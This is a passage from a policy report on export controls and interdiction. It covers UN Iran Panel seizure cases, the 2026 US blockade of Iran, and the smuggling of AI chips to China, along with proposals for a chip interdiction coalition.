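| 1,767 valves for the Arak reactor | Germany and a third country, 2007 to 2011 | German export controls | 1,163 reportedly reached Iran |
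| Seven machine tools | Spain, through a front company in Turkey, April 2010 | Spain had refused export licences | The company shipped them anyway |
| 28 boxes of carbon fibre | Bahrain, 2010 | Bahrain said the fibre met the UN control threshold | Bahrain stopped the shipment, but the fibre may have been counterfeit |
| 18 valves | Sweden | Unlisted goods; suspicious payments and false papers | Sweden seized them |
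| 200 steel bellows (flexible metal joints) | An unnamed state, in transit by express parcel | Unlisted goods; suspected end user | The state confiscated them |
| 670 inverters | Between China and Iran, November 2012 | Unlisted goods; catch-all control | A government stopped them |
| 7.2 tonnes of carbon fibre | Aboard the *Shahraz*, bound for Iran, December 2012 | Goods on the UN lists | A government seized them |
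| A fibre-optic gyroscope, used in navigation | An unnamed state, reported in April 2013 | A middleman planned to send it on to Iran | The goods went back to France |
| Two shipments of carbon fibre | From the United States | Goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list | One reached Iran |

The 2014 report covers 30 cases of dual-use goods, and in all but one a third country stopped the shipment. Only three of the cases involved goods on the UN lists. In the others, governments had intelligence that the goods were for a banned programme and used catch-all controls. A state whose catch-all controls didn't cover goods in transit would have struggled to stop most of these shipments.

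Nineteen of the 30 consignments were shipped from China, three from India and one from South Africa. None of these countries has endorsed the PSI. China was obliged as a UN member to enforce the sanctions, but the shipments left its ports anyway. The best remaining chance to intercept them was at a port along the way, which a smuggler might avoid by finding a direct ship.

The carbon fibre on the *Shahraz* illustrates the problem. Toray, a Japanese company, had made it, and the sender shipped it from China to a private individual in Mashhad, Iran. The Iran Panel sent a sample to Toray, which confirmed that the fibre was above the control threshold. The sender's address and fax number turned out to belong to a shipping company under UN sanctions. Few governments would have time to make these checks before deciding whether to hold a container.

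In most cases the evidence was thinner. The Iran Panel received no shipping documents in eight of the 30 cases. In another eight, the documents named only a private individual as the recipient. The steel bellows went to a man in Tehran whose address matched that of a company with suspected links to enrichment, but the Iran Panel couldn't conclude that anyone had broken the sanctions. It could reach that conclusion about the Arak valves because it had the buyers' documents.

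The other seizures were not necessarily mistakes, since the governments that made them may have had intelligence they wouldn't share. But some of the goods may well have been for ordinary factories, so it would be wrong to count every seizure as a loss to the nuclear programme.

Suppliers also refused orders. The 2014 report describes four attempts in 2010 and 2011 to buy a total of 145 tonnes of carbon fibre, about 20 times the cargo of the *Shahraz*. None of it was exported. One Iranian company wanted 100 tonnes of a controlled type to strengthen concrete, although glass fibre is cheaper and more common for that purpose. Another buyer had an apparently forged commercial licence and an address that matched no known record.

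The total may overstate real demand, since several buyers could have been trying to fill the same order, and three of the four orders were for lower grades. Even so, an alert salesperson could do as much as a customs service at much lower cost. The initiative has held workshops for industry, but these refusals depended mainly on manufacturers and export controls, which predate it.

### Weapons leaving Iran

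Iran also exported weapons, despite a 2007 Security Council ban. In its first report, the Iran Panel found that most of the cases it had inspected were arms exports, and that most of the reported arms cases involved Syria. These exports need separate treatment because seizing rockets leaving Iran does not hinder the enrichment programme. The weapons were also conventional, so the Statement of Interdiction Principles doesn't cover them.

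Turkey made a Syria-bound cargo plane land at Diyarbakir and searched it. Airlines could avoid such searches by flying over Iraq, and several states told the Iran Panel that Iranian arms were reaching Syria that way. Iraqi officials denied this, saying they had checked 64 flights since March 2012 and found nothing.

Both countries have endorsed the PSI and had the same power to make a plane land. The difference in results may come from which flights they chose, how thoroughly they searched or how much they wanted to find something. Iraq's inspections might also have deterred the shipments, though the states that complained evidently didn't think they had.

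The *Jihan* was smuggling portable anti-aircraft missiles, rockets and explosives from Iran to Yemen in compartments behind its diesel tanks. Searchers could open the compartments only after emptying the tanks, and a third country's coast guard inspected the ship twice without stopping it. The US Navy and the coast guard of Yemen, which had been the buyer in the So San case, finally stopped it in Yemen's territorial waters.

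Five members of the Iran Panel concluded that Iran had broken the arms ban in the case of the *Jihan*. Three said only that it probably had, because nobody could establish where or when the weapons were loaded.

In March 2014 the Israeli navy stopped the *Klos C* in the Red Sea and found 40 rockets and about 400,000 rounds of ammunition among bags of cement. Israel said the weapons were loaded at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The ship flew Panama's flag, and Panama's boarding agreement with the United States gives Israel no rights. Israel would therefore have needed Panama's consent or some other legal ground to board.

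### Did the seizures slow enrichment?

In 2011 the Iran Panel found that sanctions as a whole were constraining Iran's purchases and therefore slowing its nuclear and missile work. A year later it was more cautious and said they were slowing the purchase of "some critical items" while enrichment continued. In neither assessment did the panel estimate the length of the delay or separate the effect of interdiction from that of export controls.

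The best case for a real delay concerns advanced centrifuges. Iran's basic model, the IR-1, has an aluminium rotor. The newer IR-2m has a carbon-fibre rotor, and experts estimate that it has four to five times the capacity. Iran could shape the rotors itself but had to import the fibre. It began testing this generation of machines in early 2008 but did not start installing them in large numbers until early 2013, when it planned to fill a unit with space for about 3,000.

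A shortage of fibre could explain part of that five-year gap. Rotors are light, so the 7.2 tonnes on the *Shahraz* could probably have supplied a great many of them. But engineering problems could also explain the gap, and little is known about how Iran made the machines. Iran was already installing them in 2013, so it must have had some fibre by then or expected to get it.

Export controls also limited Iran's choice of suppliers. It preferred well-known, high-quality ones, but had to accept valves from another country for Arak. It was also learning to make more of its own equipment, partly by copying foreign parts. In the year to June 2014, the Iran Panel inspected more shipments of raw materials than before, which suggests that Iran needed fewer finished parts. Seizing a shipment then matters mainly if the material is hard to replace. Carbon fibre is widely sold for civilian use, and one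 state told the Iran Panel that traders were reselling surplus stock at a discount as it neared its expiry date.

The missile evidence is also ambiguous. Iran didn't publicly test the Sejil, its longest-range solid-fuel missile, between 2011 and mid-2014. The Iran Panel thought Iran might lack parts or fuel ingredients, or might be satisfied with the missile, prefer other models or want to avoid upsetting the nuclear talks. In 2013 Iran paraded 20 launch vehicles for the Sejil, which suggests it hadn't abandoned the project. In 2015 it tested another missile, the Emad, and the UN experts found that Iran had tried to buy high-grade titanium alloy bars, Army Technology reported.

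Negotiation interrupted the nuclear programme more visibly than any seizure. Under an interim deal that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, stopped installing more centrifuges and halted work on the Arak reactor. Sanctions may have helped bring about the deal, since Iran's supreme leader had called them "painful and crippling" in 2012, when American and European restrictions on banks and oil were hurting the whole economy. The loss of a few containers of valves would hardly have had that effect.

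Seizures became rarer around the same time. One government that had made many seizures reported only two in the second half of 2013. Iran may have been buying less or hiding its purchases better, or governments may have been less willing to report it during the talks.

Interdiction and export controls therefore probably made Iran's advanced centrifuges slower and more expensive to build, but they didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium. In 2026 the United States was still demanding that Iran end enrichment and hand over its enriched material.

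### The gap in UN powers after 2016

The UN rules on inspecting and seizing Iranian cargo lapsed in January 2016, but governments kept their own export and customs laws. Most of the seizures in the 2014 report had relied on national catch-all controls. The lapse also ended the Iran Panel, the main public source of detailed cases, so the drop in published seizures after 2015 is weak evidence of how much Iran was buying.

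The dispute over whether the old resolutions took effect again in September 2025 has also affected monitoring. Despite Russian and Chinese objections, Britain told the Council that the sanctions committee again had to report at least every 90 days, according to a United Nations transcript.

China's position matters most for procurement because most of the shipments in the 2014 report left from there. If China regards the resolutions as void, it won't feel bound by them to stop goods leaving its ports, and other governments will have to intercept the cargo in transit.

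Even the restored sanctions would have gaps. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, the 2010 ban on sending arms to Iran did not cover larger land-based surface-to-air missile systems or most small arms, although the UN Security Council asked states to show restraint in selling them.

### The blockade of Iranian ports

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. In April, after peace talks in Islamabad failed, the US Navy began stopping ships going to or from Iranian ports. It had turned back 39 by the time it boarded the container ship *Blue Star III* later that month, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Forces Search and Release Containership Suspected of Violating Blockade on Iran*. Marines searched the ship and let it go when they found it wasn't going to call at an Iranian port.

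By early June, American forces had fired on six ships that refused to obey, according to AFP's *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean*. The United States later suspended the blockade, then resumed it on 14 July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. On 5 October it turned back what the Navy called the 130th commercial vessel, according to Seapower's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026). That count probably starts in July. Hilotin's *US Navy tightens grip* (2026) counts 72 ships for part of the earlier phase and separately counts 24 for about the first two weeks of the new one.

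The law of naval warfare lets a state at war blockade its enemy's ports if it announces the blockade, can enforce it and treats ships of all flags alike. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said it would apply its blockade of Iran "impartially against vessels of all nations" (Ismay, *How the US naval blockade of Iran might work*). This power exists only in wartime, whereas the PSI works within peacetime law.

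The United States also boarded a tanker, the *Davina*, in the Indian Ocean on 4 June, and gave a peacetime reason. DVIDS's *USINDOPACOM Conducts Maritime Interdiction Operation in International Waters* (2026), an official military release, describes a "right-of-visit boarding" of a "sanctioned stateless vessel". Spain also cited statelessness when it boarded the *So San*. American sanctions alone wouldn't have justified boarding another country's ship. The US Treasury had sanctioned the *Davina* for carrying Iranian oil to China, which isn't directly related to weapons parts.

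A blockading navy doesn't need the flag state's permission, so the two-hour and four-hour limits in the American boarding agreements don't matter. If a crew refuses to stop, marines can board by force. In 2011 the Americans let the *Light* go when its crew refused, but in 2026 a captain who refused risked having his ship disabled. The same power also exposes innocent ships, such as the *Blue Star III*, to searches.

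Gulf News' *US blockade of Iran* gives the blockade's aims as cutting Iran's oil income and reducing the threat to shipping in the strait. The blockade covers everything going to or from an Iranian port, while the PSI targets particular shipments of weapons goods. The Navy therefore needs to know only where a ship is going, which is usually much easier to find out than whether a container holds inverters or food. But ordinary importers lose their goods along with the weapons programme.

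The US blockade of the Strait of Hormuz cost far more than the roughly $1 million a year that the US Defense Department had planned to spend on the PSI, though that figure left out the cost of ships. The United States began the blockade with more than 15 warships, according to Hindustan Times' *How US Navy is enforcing Strait of Hormuz blockade*, and later had more than 20. Seizing a ship is also expensive, because the navy has to find a crew for it and somewhere to keep it. Ismay notes that tankers seized earlier over Venezuelan oil had cost the United States tens of millions of dollars to hold, and that it couldn't sell their oil without a judge's permission. Turning a ship back is cheaper, but the owner keeps the cargo and can try again.

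These accounts of the boardings name only American forces. The United States is a PSI member, and other members may have helped less directly. The Hindustan Times reported that boarding teams could set out from nearby Gulf countries, which are PSI members. A British navy office published an advisory for merchant ships about the blockade. Neither amounts to a joint PSI operation.

The blockade is probably most effective against oil, which Iran exports in large tankers from a few terminals. It is less suited to stopping nuclear and missile parts, because Iran can receive small goods by land or air, or by ship across the Caspian Sea, where the US Navy can't patrol. The 200 steel bellows that an unnamed state confiscated were sent by express parcel.

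## Where AI chips and chipmaking machines could be stopped

AI chips are more like the valves and carbon fibre that Iran bought than like North Korea's rockets, because companies sell them openly for civilian use, often through several dealers and a trading hub. No group of states has yet tried to keep AI chips from a prohibited project, meaning an AI development effort that the group has agreed to forbid or to deny supplies. The closest test is the American attempt, since October 2022, to keep the most powerful chips out of China. That ban is simpler to enforce than a ban on one project because it covers a whole country, and customs officers can check a shipment's destination on its waybill but not how the buyer will use the chips.

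### From the factory to the data centre

The companies and officials who know where a chip is going often can't stop it, and those who could stop it often don't know.

| Stage | Who has the information | Who can stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory and packaging plant | The factory, which knows the design and the customer who ordered it | The factory, or the government that controls its exports |
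| Server maker | The server maker, and often the chip designer, who know the first buyer | Either company, by refusing the order, or customs in the exporting country |
| Distributor | Each dealer, who may know only the next buyer | The dealer, or a supplier that cuts the dealer off |
| Trans-shipment hub | Freight companies and local customs, whose papers may be false | Local customs |
| Data centre | The operator, who knows which chips are there and who uses them | The host government, or suppliers that withhold further chips and support |

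Only a few factories make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, had an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market in 2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). It designs the chips and contracts out the manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. A factory can refuse an order if it knows who the real customer is.

That condition seems to have failed at least once. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei, a Chinese company that the United States had blacklisted in 2019. The dies would be enough for at least 750,000 AI chips, several times the number that smugglers probably brought into China in 2024. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, however.

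The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has since set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging firms in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Since November 2026, BIS has also required these companies to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

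Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers, usually eight to a server. Nvidia often helps negotiate large orders, so it can know about a big buyer even when another company makes the sale. An order for about 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an Nvidia inspection, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). But the Chinese buyer had set up a Malaysian company to place the order, and its broker had rented space in a Malaysian data centre to show the inspectors. The chips went to China some weeks later.

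After the first sale, servers may pass through several dealers, and Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling starts here. Dealers have little reason to ask where a server will end up, because US law makes an exporter criminally liable only for wilful violations. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. It had only $55 million for enforcement in 2024, and one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

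In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas proposes certifying distributors and requiring them to use approved freight companies. Those companies would report any shipment that did not arrive on time, so that BIS could send its few inspectors to the most suspicious buyers. The scheme would work better against a shipment that disappeared in transit than against one that arrived, sat in a warehouse and was then sent elsewhere.

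Whether goods can be stopped at a transshipment hub depends on local law. In one Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time, so American customs officers had no obvious breach to find. The clearest breach came when the goods went on to China, and by then only officials in Asia could intervene.

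Governments have started to close this gap. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for American AI chips leaving or crossing its territory, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except those going to certain American-owned buyers. It also requires licences for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Emirates all belong to the PSI, but its principles cover weapons-related goods, so membership doesn't commit them to intercept AI chips.

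An inspector at a data centre can at least count the chips that have arrived. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 in its checks. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that none did. Nvidia said it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The United States blacklisted the company in November 2026 after an investigation of more than two years, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

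### The prosecutions of 2026

In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers worth $2.5 billion to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and senior executive of the company that made the servers, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use and had them repackaged in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025.

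The scheme also shows how weak an inspection can be. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers when the manufacturer's auditors came in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Prosecutors didn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro identified itself in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it isn't a defendant. It has said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large.

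EconoTimes reports five such American cases, with 14 defendants. In Tampa, prosecutors say Janford Realtor bought processors for China and never completed a property deal. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were replaced at a warehouse with those of a brand that doesn't exist. Authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In Taiwan, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China.

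These cases show that governments can find smugglers, but mostly after the chips have gone. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges ten months after the $510 million in servers allegedly left for China. Investigators can reconstruct a year of sales from one arrested broker's messages, but to stop a shipment, customs officers need to know about it while it is still in the warehouse.

### How many chips reached China

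Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They broke two smuggling pathways into factors, such as the number of sellers and the chips each sells in a year, and gave every factor a range based on press reports. They combined these ranges into a distribution of possible totals.

The range is wide mostly because sales per seller are so uncertain. According to Epoch AI, which reused these inputs, China probably had between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The high sales figure is almost 60 times the low one. In a rough calculation, middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips a year. The two lowest values give fewer than 8,000, and the two highest give 1.8 million.

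Epoch AI's own estimate, published in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2023, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is about 466,000.

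The figure combines two calculations. One multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, as above. The other starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

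The estimated total depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators notice. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged chips really arrived. If investigators notice 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is 250,000, but if they notice 10 per cent, it is 2 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI used roughly the same range of rates, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

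For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median estimate is 169,000 chips, fairly close to Grunewald and Fist's. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because Epoch AI borrowed some of their inputs and both used many of the same news reports. Researchers who count only documented shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and institutes buying 56 restricted chips in about six months. Its method misses any shipment whose papers don't mention the chips.

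After Sun's guilty plea, it is hard to maintain that there is no evidence of smuggling to China, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did for years. At Epoch AI's average price for the Supermicro case, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, so if the allegation is true, a cautious minimum for the total smuggled is in the tens of thousands. A more precise estimate would depend largely on guesses about undetected smuggling.

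### Chips that China can buy legally

Some powerful chips can go to China with a licence. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips. President Donald Trump said the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

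HeadTopics reported that licensing data released by a House committee in November 2026 show the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, however, and Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s.

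Licensed sales make interdiction harder because an H200 on its way to Shenzhen may be legal or smuggled, and a customs officer in a third country would have to ask the US government which. The rules also change quickly. Nvidia's weaker H20, designed to comply with earlier limits, needed an export licence from April 2025. The United States lifted the restriction in July, and China then imposed its own restrictions on importing the chip. Holding a shipment of H20s at a port in June would therefore have achieved little by August.

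### Why airports matter more than navies

An order of 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. If each server weighs about 130 kg and a large freighter aircraft carries about 100 tonnes (round figures, for illustration), the shipment would weigh about 160 tonnes and need two flights. Newer systems weigh more per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once put the company's 72-chip Grace Blackwell system at nearly 1.8 tonnes. Enough of these systems to hold 10,000 chips would weigh about 250 tonnes and need three flights.

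The cargo is light for its value. At $50,000 a chip, the price implied by the $120 million order, 10,000 chips are worth $500 million, or about $3 million a tonne. A smuggler can easily afford air freight and has little reason to spend weeks shipping such goods by sea.

A smuggler also wouldn't fill whole aircraft. Even 140,000 chips, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, would weigh only about six tonnes a day if shipped evenly over a year, a tiny share of the freight that passes through a large cargo airport. If smugglers split the chips among several airports and mislabeled them, inspectors would struggle to find them without a tip.

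Navies could therefore do very little. According to the Financial Times, which Grunewald and Fist quote, merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers or chips to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen. The last part of that journey is over land, where warships can't intercept it. Any chips that go by sea travel in containers that a boarding party could hardly search. The useful places to act are the airports and ports where the goods change carriers, and the customs offices where their papers are checked.

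The smugglers in the large cases allegedly used ordinary freight companies. Huang has argued, correctly, that a Grace Blackwell system is too heavy to smuggle in a pocket or a backpack, but its weight does not rule out smuggling it by freight.

### Chipmaking machines

The machines that make advanced chips are much easier to control than the chips themselves. Few companies build them, notably ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML's scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet scanners used for the most advanced chips. Such a scanner is about as big as a bus and travels in many crates, and ASML's own engineers have to assemble and adjust it. A buyer could hardly obtain one without ASML's knowledge, so the Dutch government can stop the sale by refusing an export licence, and a customs search would add very little to that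 control.

The maker also keeps some control over machines it has already delivered, because they need maintenance and spare parts. Congress has argued over how much of this control to use. An earlier version of the Match Act, a bill to tighten American controls on chipmaking tools, would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing some of the machines they had sold to China. The early December 2026 version would require them to get US permission for this servicing, Eastland reports. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then extend the controls to foreign companies.

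Parts and older machines would be harder to intercept. A replacement pump or lens fits in a parcel and may also suit an unrestricted machine. A used machine can pass through dealers after its first owner replaces it, and older models are easier to run without the maker's help. An officer who found such goods would face the same problem as with the valves for Iran's reactor, which looked like ordinary industrial equipment. Smugglers could also hide shipments within the large legal trade with China, which ASML expects to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

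Even so, controls on the machines seem to have had a large effect. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that they have kept SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, at 7 nanometres, an older manufacturing generation. Even on very generous assumptions about its output, Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. CFR wants the controls to stay, so it is not a neutral source. But if its figures are even roughly right, refusing to sell a few kinds of machine has deprived China of far more computing power than seizing finished chips has.

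### What interdiction can't reach

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country, so that no goods cross its own border. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could do this with advanced chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

American exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or 21 other countries, or in Macau. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips at full power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several of them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*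 (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the operator starts renting them to such companies.

At a data centre, the operator has to do the work that customs does at a border. Exporters must obtain records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. An operator that breaks the rule mainly risks losing its supply of new chips, which should worry a growing company more than one that already has all the chips it needs.

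Interdiction also can't stop a country from making its own chips, except by keeping out the machines, parts and materials its factories need. China's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but a prohibited project might need only enough chips for its own work, and a government could give it first claim on domestic production.

Chips already delivered are out of reach too. China has an unknown number of smuggled chips, as well as those it bought legally. Suppliers can make these chips less useful, and Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). The chips also quickly become less important relative to new supply. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Shipments of a single product line, the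 processors that Broadcom makes for Google, came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about three times the median estimate for everything smuggled to China up to the end of 2025. But an old stock of chips may still be enough for a dangerous project, even if it falls behind what the leading companies have.

Finally, model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI model, are files that anyone with a copy can send over the internet. Anyone who stole the weights of a powerful model would avoid the cost of training one and would need chips only to run or adapt it. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 included export controls on some weights, but the government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, Holland & Knight notes. Customs officers couldn't have done much to enforce the controls on weights. Protecting weights depends mainly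 on computer security at the companies that hold them.

### Location verification

Unlike a valve, a chip can run software that helps to prove where it is. Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip designers add such software, which the owner would use from time to time to show the designer or BIS that the chip isn't in China.

In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within 10 thousandths of a second, the message and reply together traveled at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server and can't be in mainland China.

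A late reply proves much less, because a slow network can make a nearby chip look distant. Operators would therefore need trusted servers fairly close to their data centres. The secret key also has to stay inside the chip, or another computer could answer for it. A chip that never replies may be in China, broken or switched off.

Even with these limits, the method would have caught the alleged trick in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server with the right label still can't sign a reply. The check would show within days or weeks which chips had gone missing and who had bought them, early enough for the supplier to refuse that buyer's next order. It wouldn't stop a shipment in transit, because the chips are switched off.

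Whether tracking chips is practical has been disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But about two weeks later the company announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. This is strong evidence that tracking is possible when the owner cooperates, but it is less clear how well the software would work against an owner who tried to deceive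 it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has considered requiring such checks through the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, but news reports differ on what the approved version would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a release from the House committee on China, described a requirement for location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill wouldn't force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch.

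*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips that lets officials reliably verify whether anyone has diverted them. Software that reports a chip's location would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site, which means the check might not rely on the chip itself. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

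A different bill, which does not concern location checks, has added to the confusion. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. The last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

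If the bill becomes law, its effect will depend heavily on which mechanism the Commerce Department picks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would let owners prepare for them. The Supermicro indictment supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly set out their dummy servers before the inspectors arrived.

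## What a chip interdiction coalition would need

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for applying the PSI's design to AI chips, but researchers have proposed parts of one, including rules for who may own advanced chips and ways for customs services to work together. The United States has brought many of the governments that such a coalition would need into a group called Pax Silica.

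### The nearest proposals

The proposal closest to the PSI's daily work is Harithas's plan for regional units of BIS experts and officers on loan from local customs authorities. The units would share intelligence, identify shipments that look risky, and interdict and investigate them. An American analyst who suspected a buyer in Malaysia could then tell a Malaysian officer in the same unit. The officer would still need a Malaysian law that let them hold the goods, and BIS would need far more staff in the region than the one export control officer it had in 2024. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* suggests helping trans-shipment states build their own export controls and supply-chain monitoring, much as PSI members train customs officers.

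Other researchers start with the rule that customs officers would enforce. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, by knowing where they are and keeping them from "rogue actors". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that made and kept a verifiable commitment to handle chips safely could buy large numbers of the most advanced ones. Other states would have restricted access.

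*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a regime modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers export controls for arms and dual-use goods. National licensing officials would consider the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity, and could cap how many chips one buyer gets. A company that broke the rules could lose its export privileges, or its access to chip-design software and firmware updates.

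Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the most ambitious plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans anyone from training an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

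The coalition would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against states that stayed outside it, and would back those controls with "strong counterproliferation efforts", which could include an interdiction coalition. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### Pax Silica

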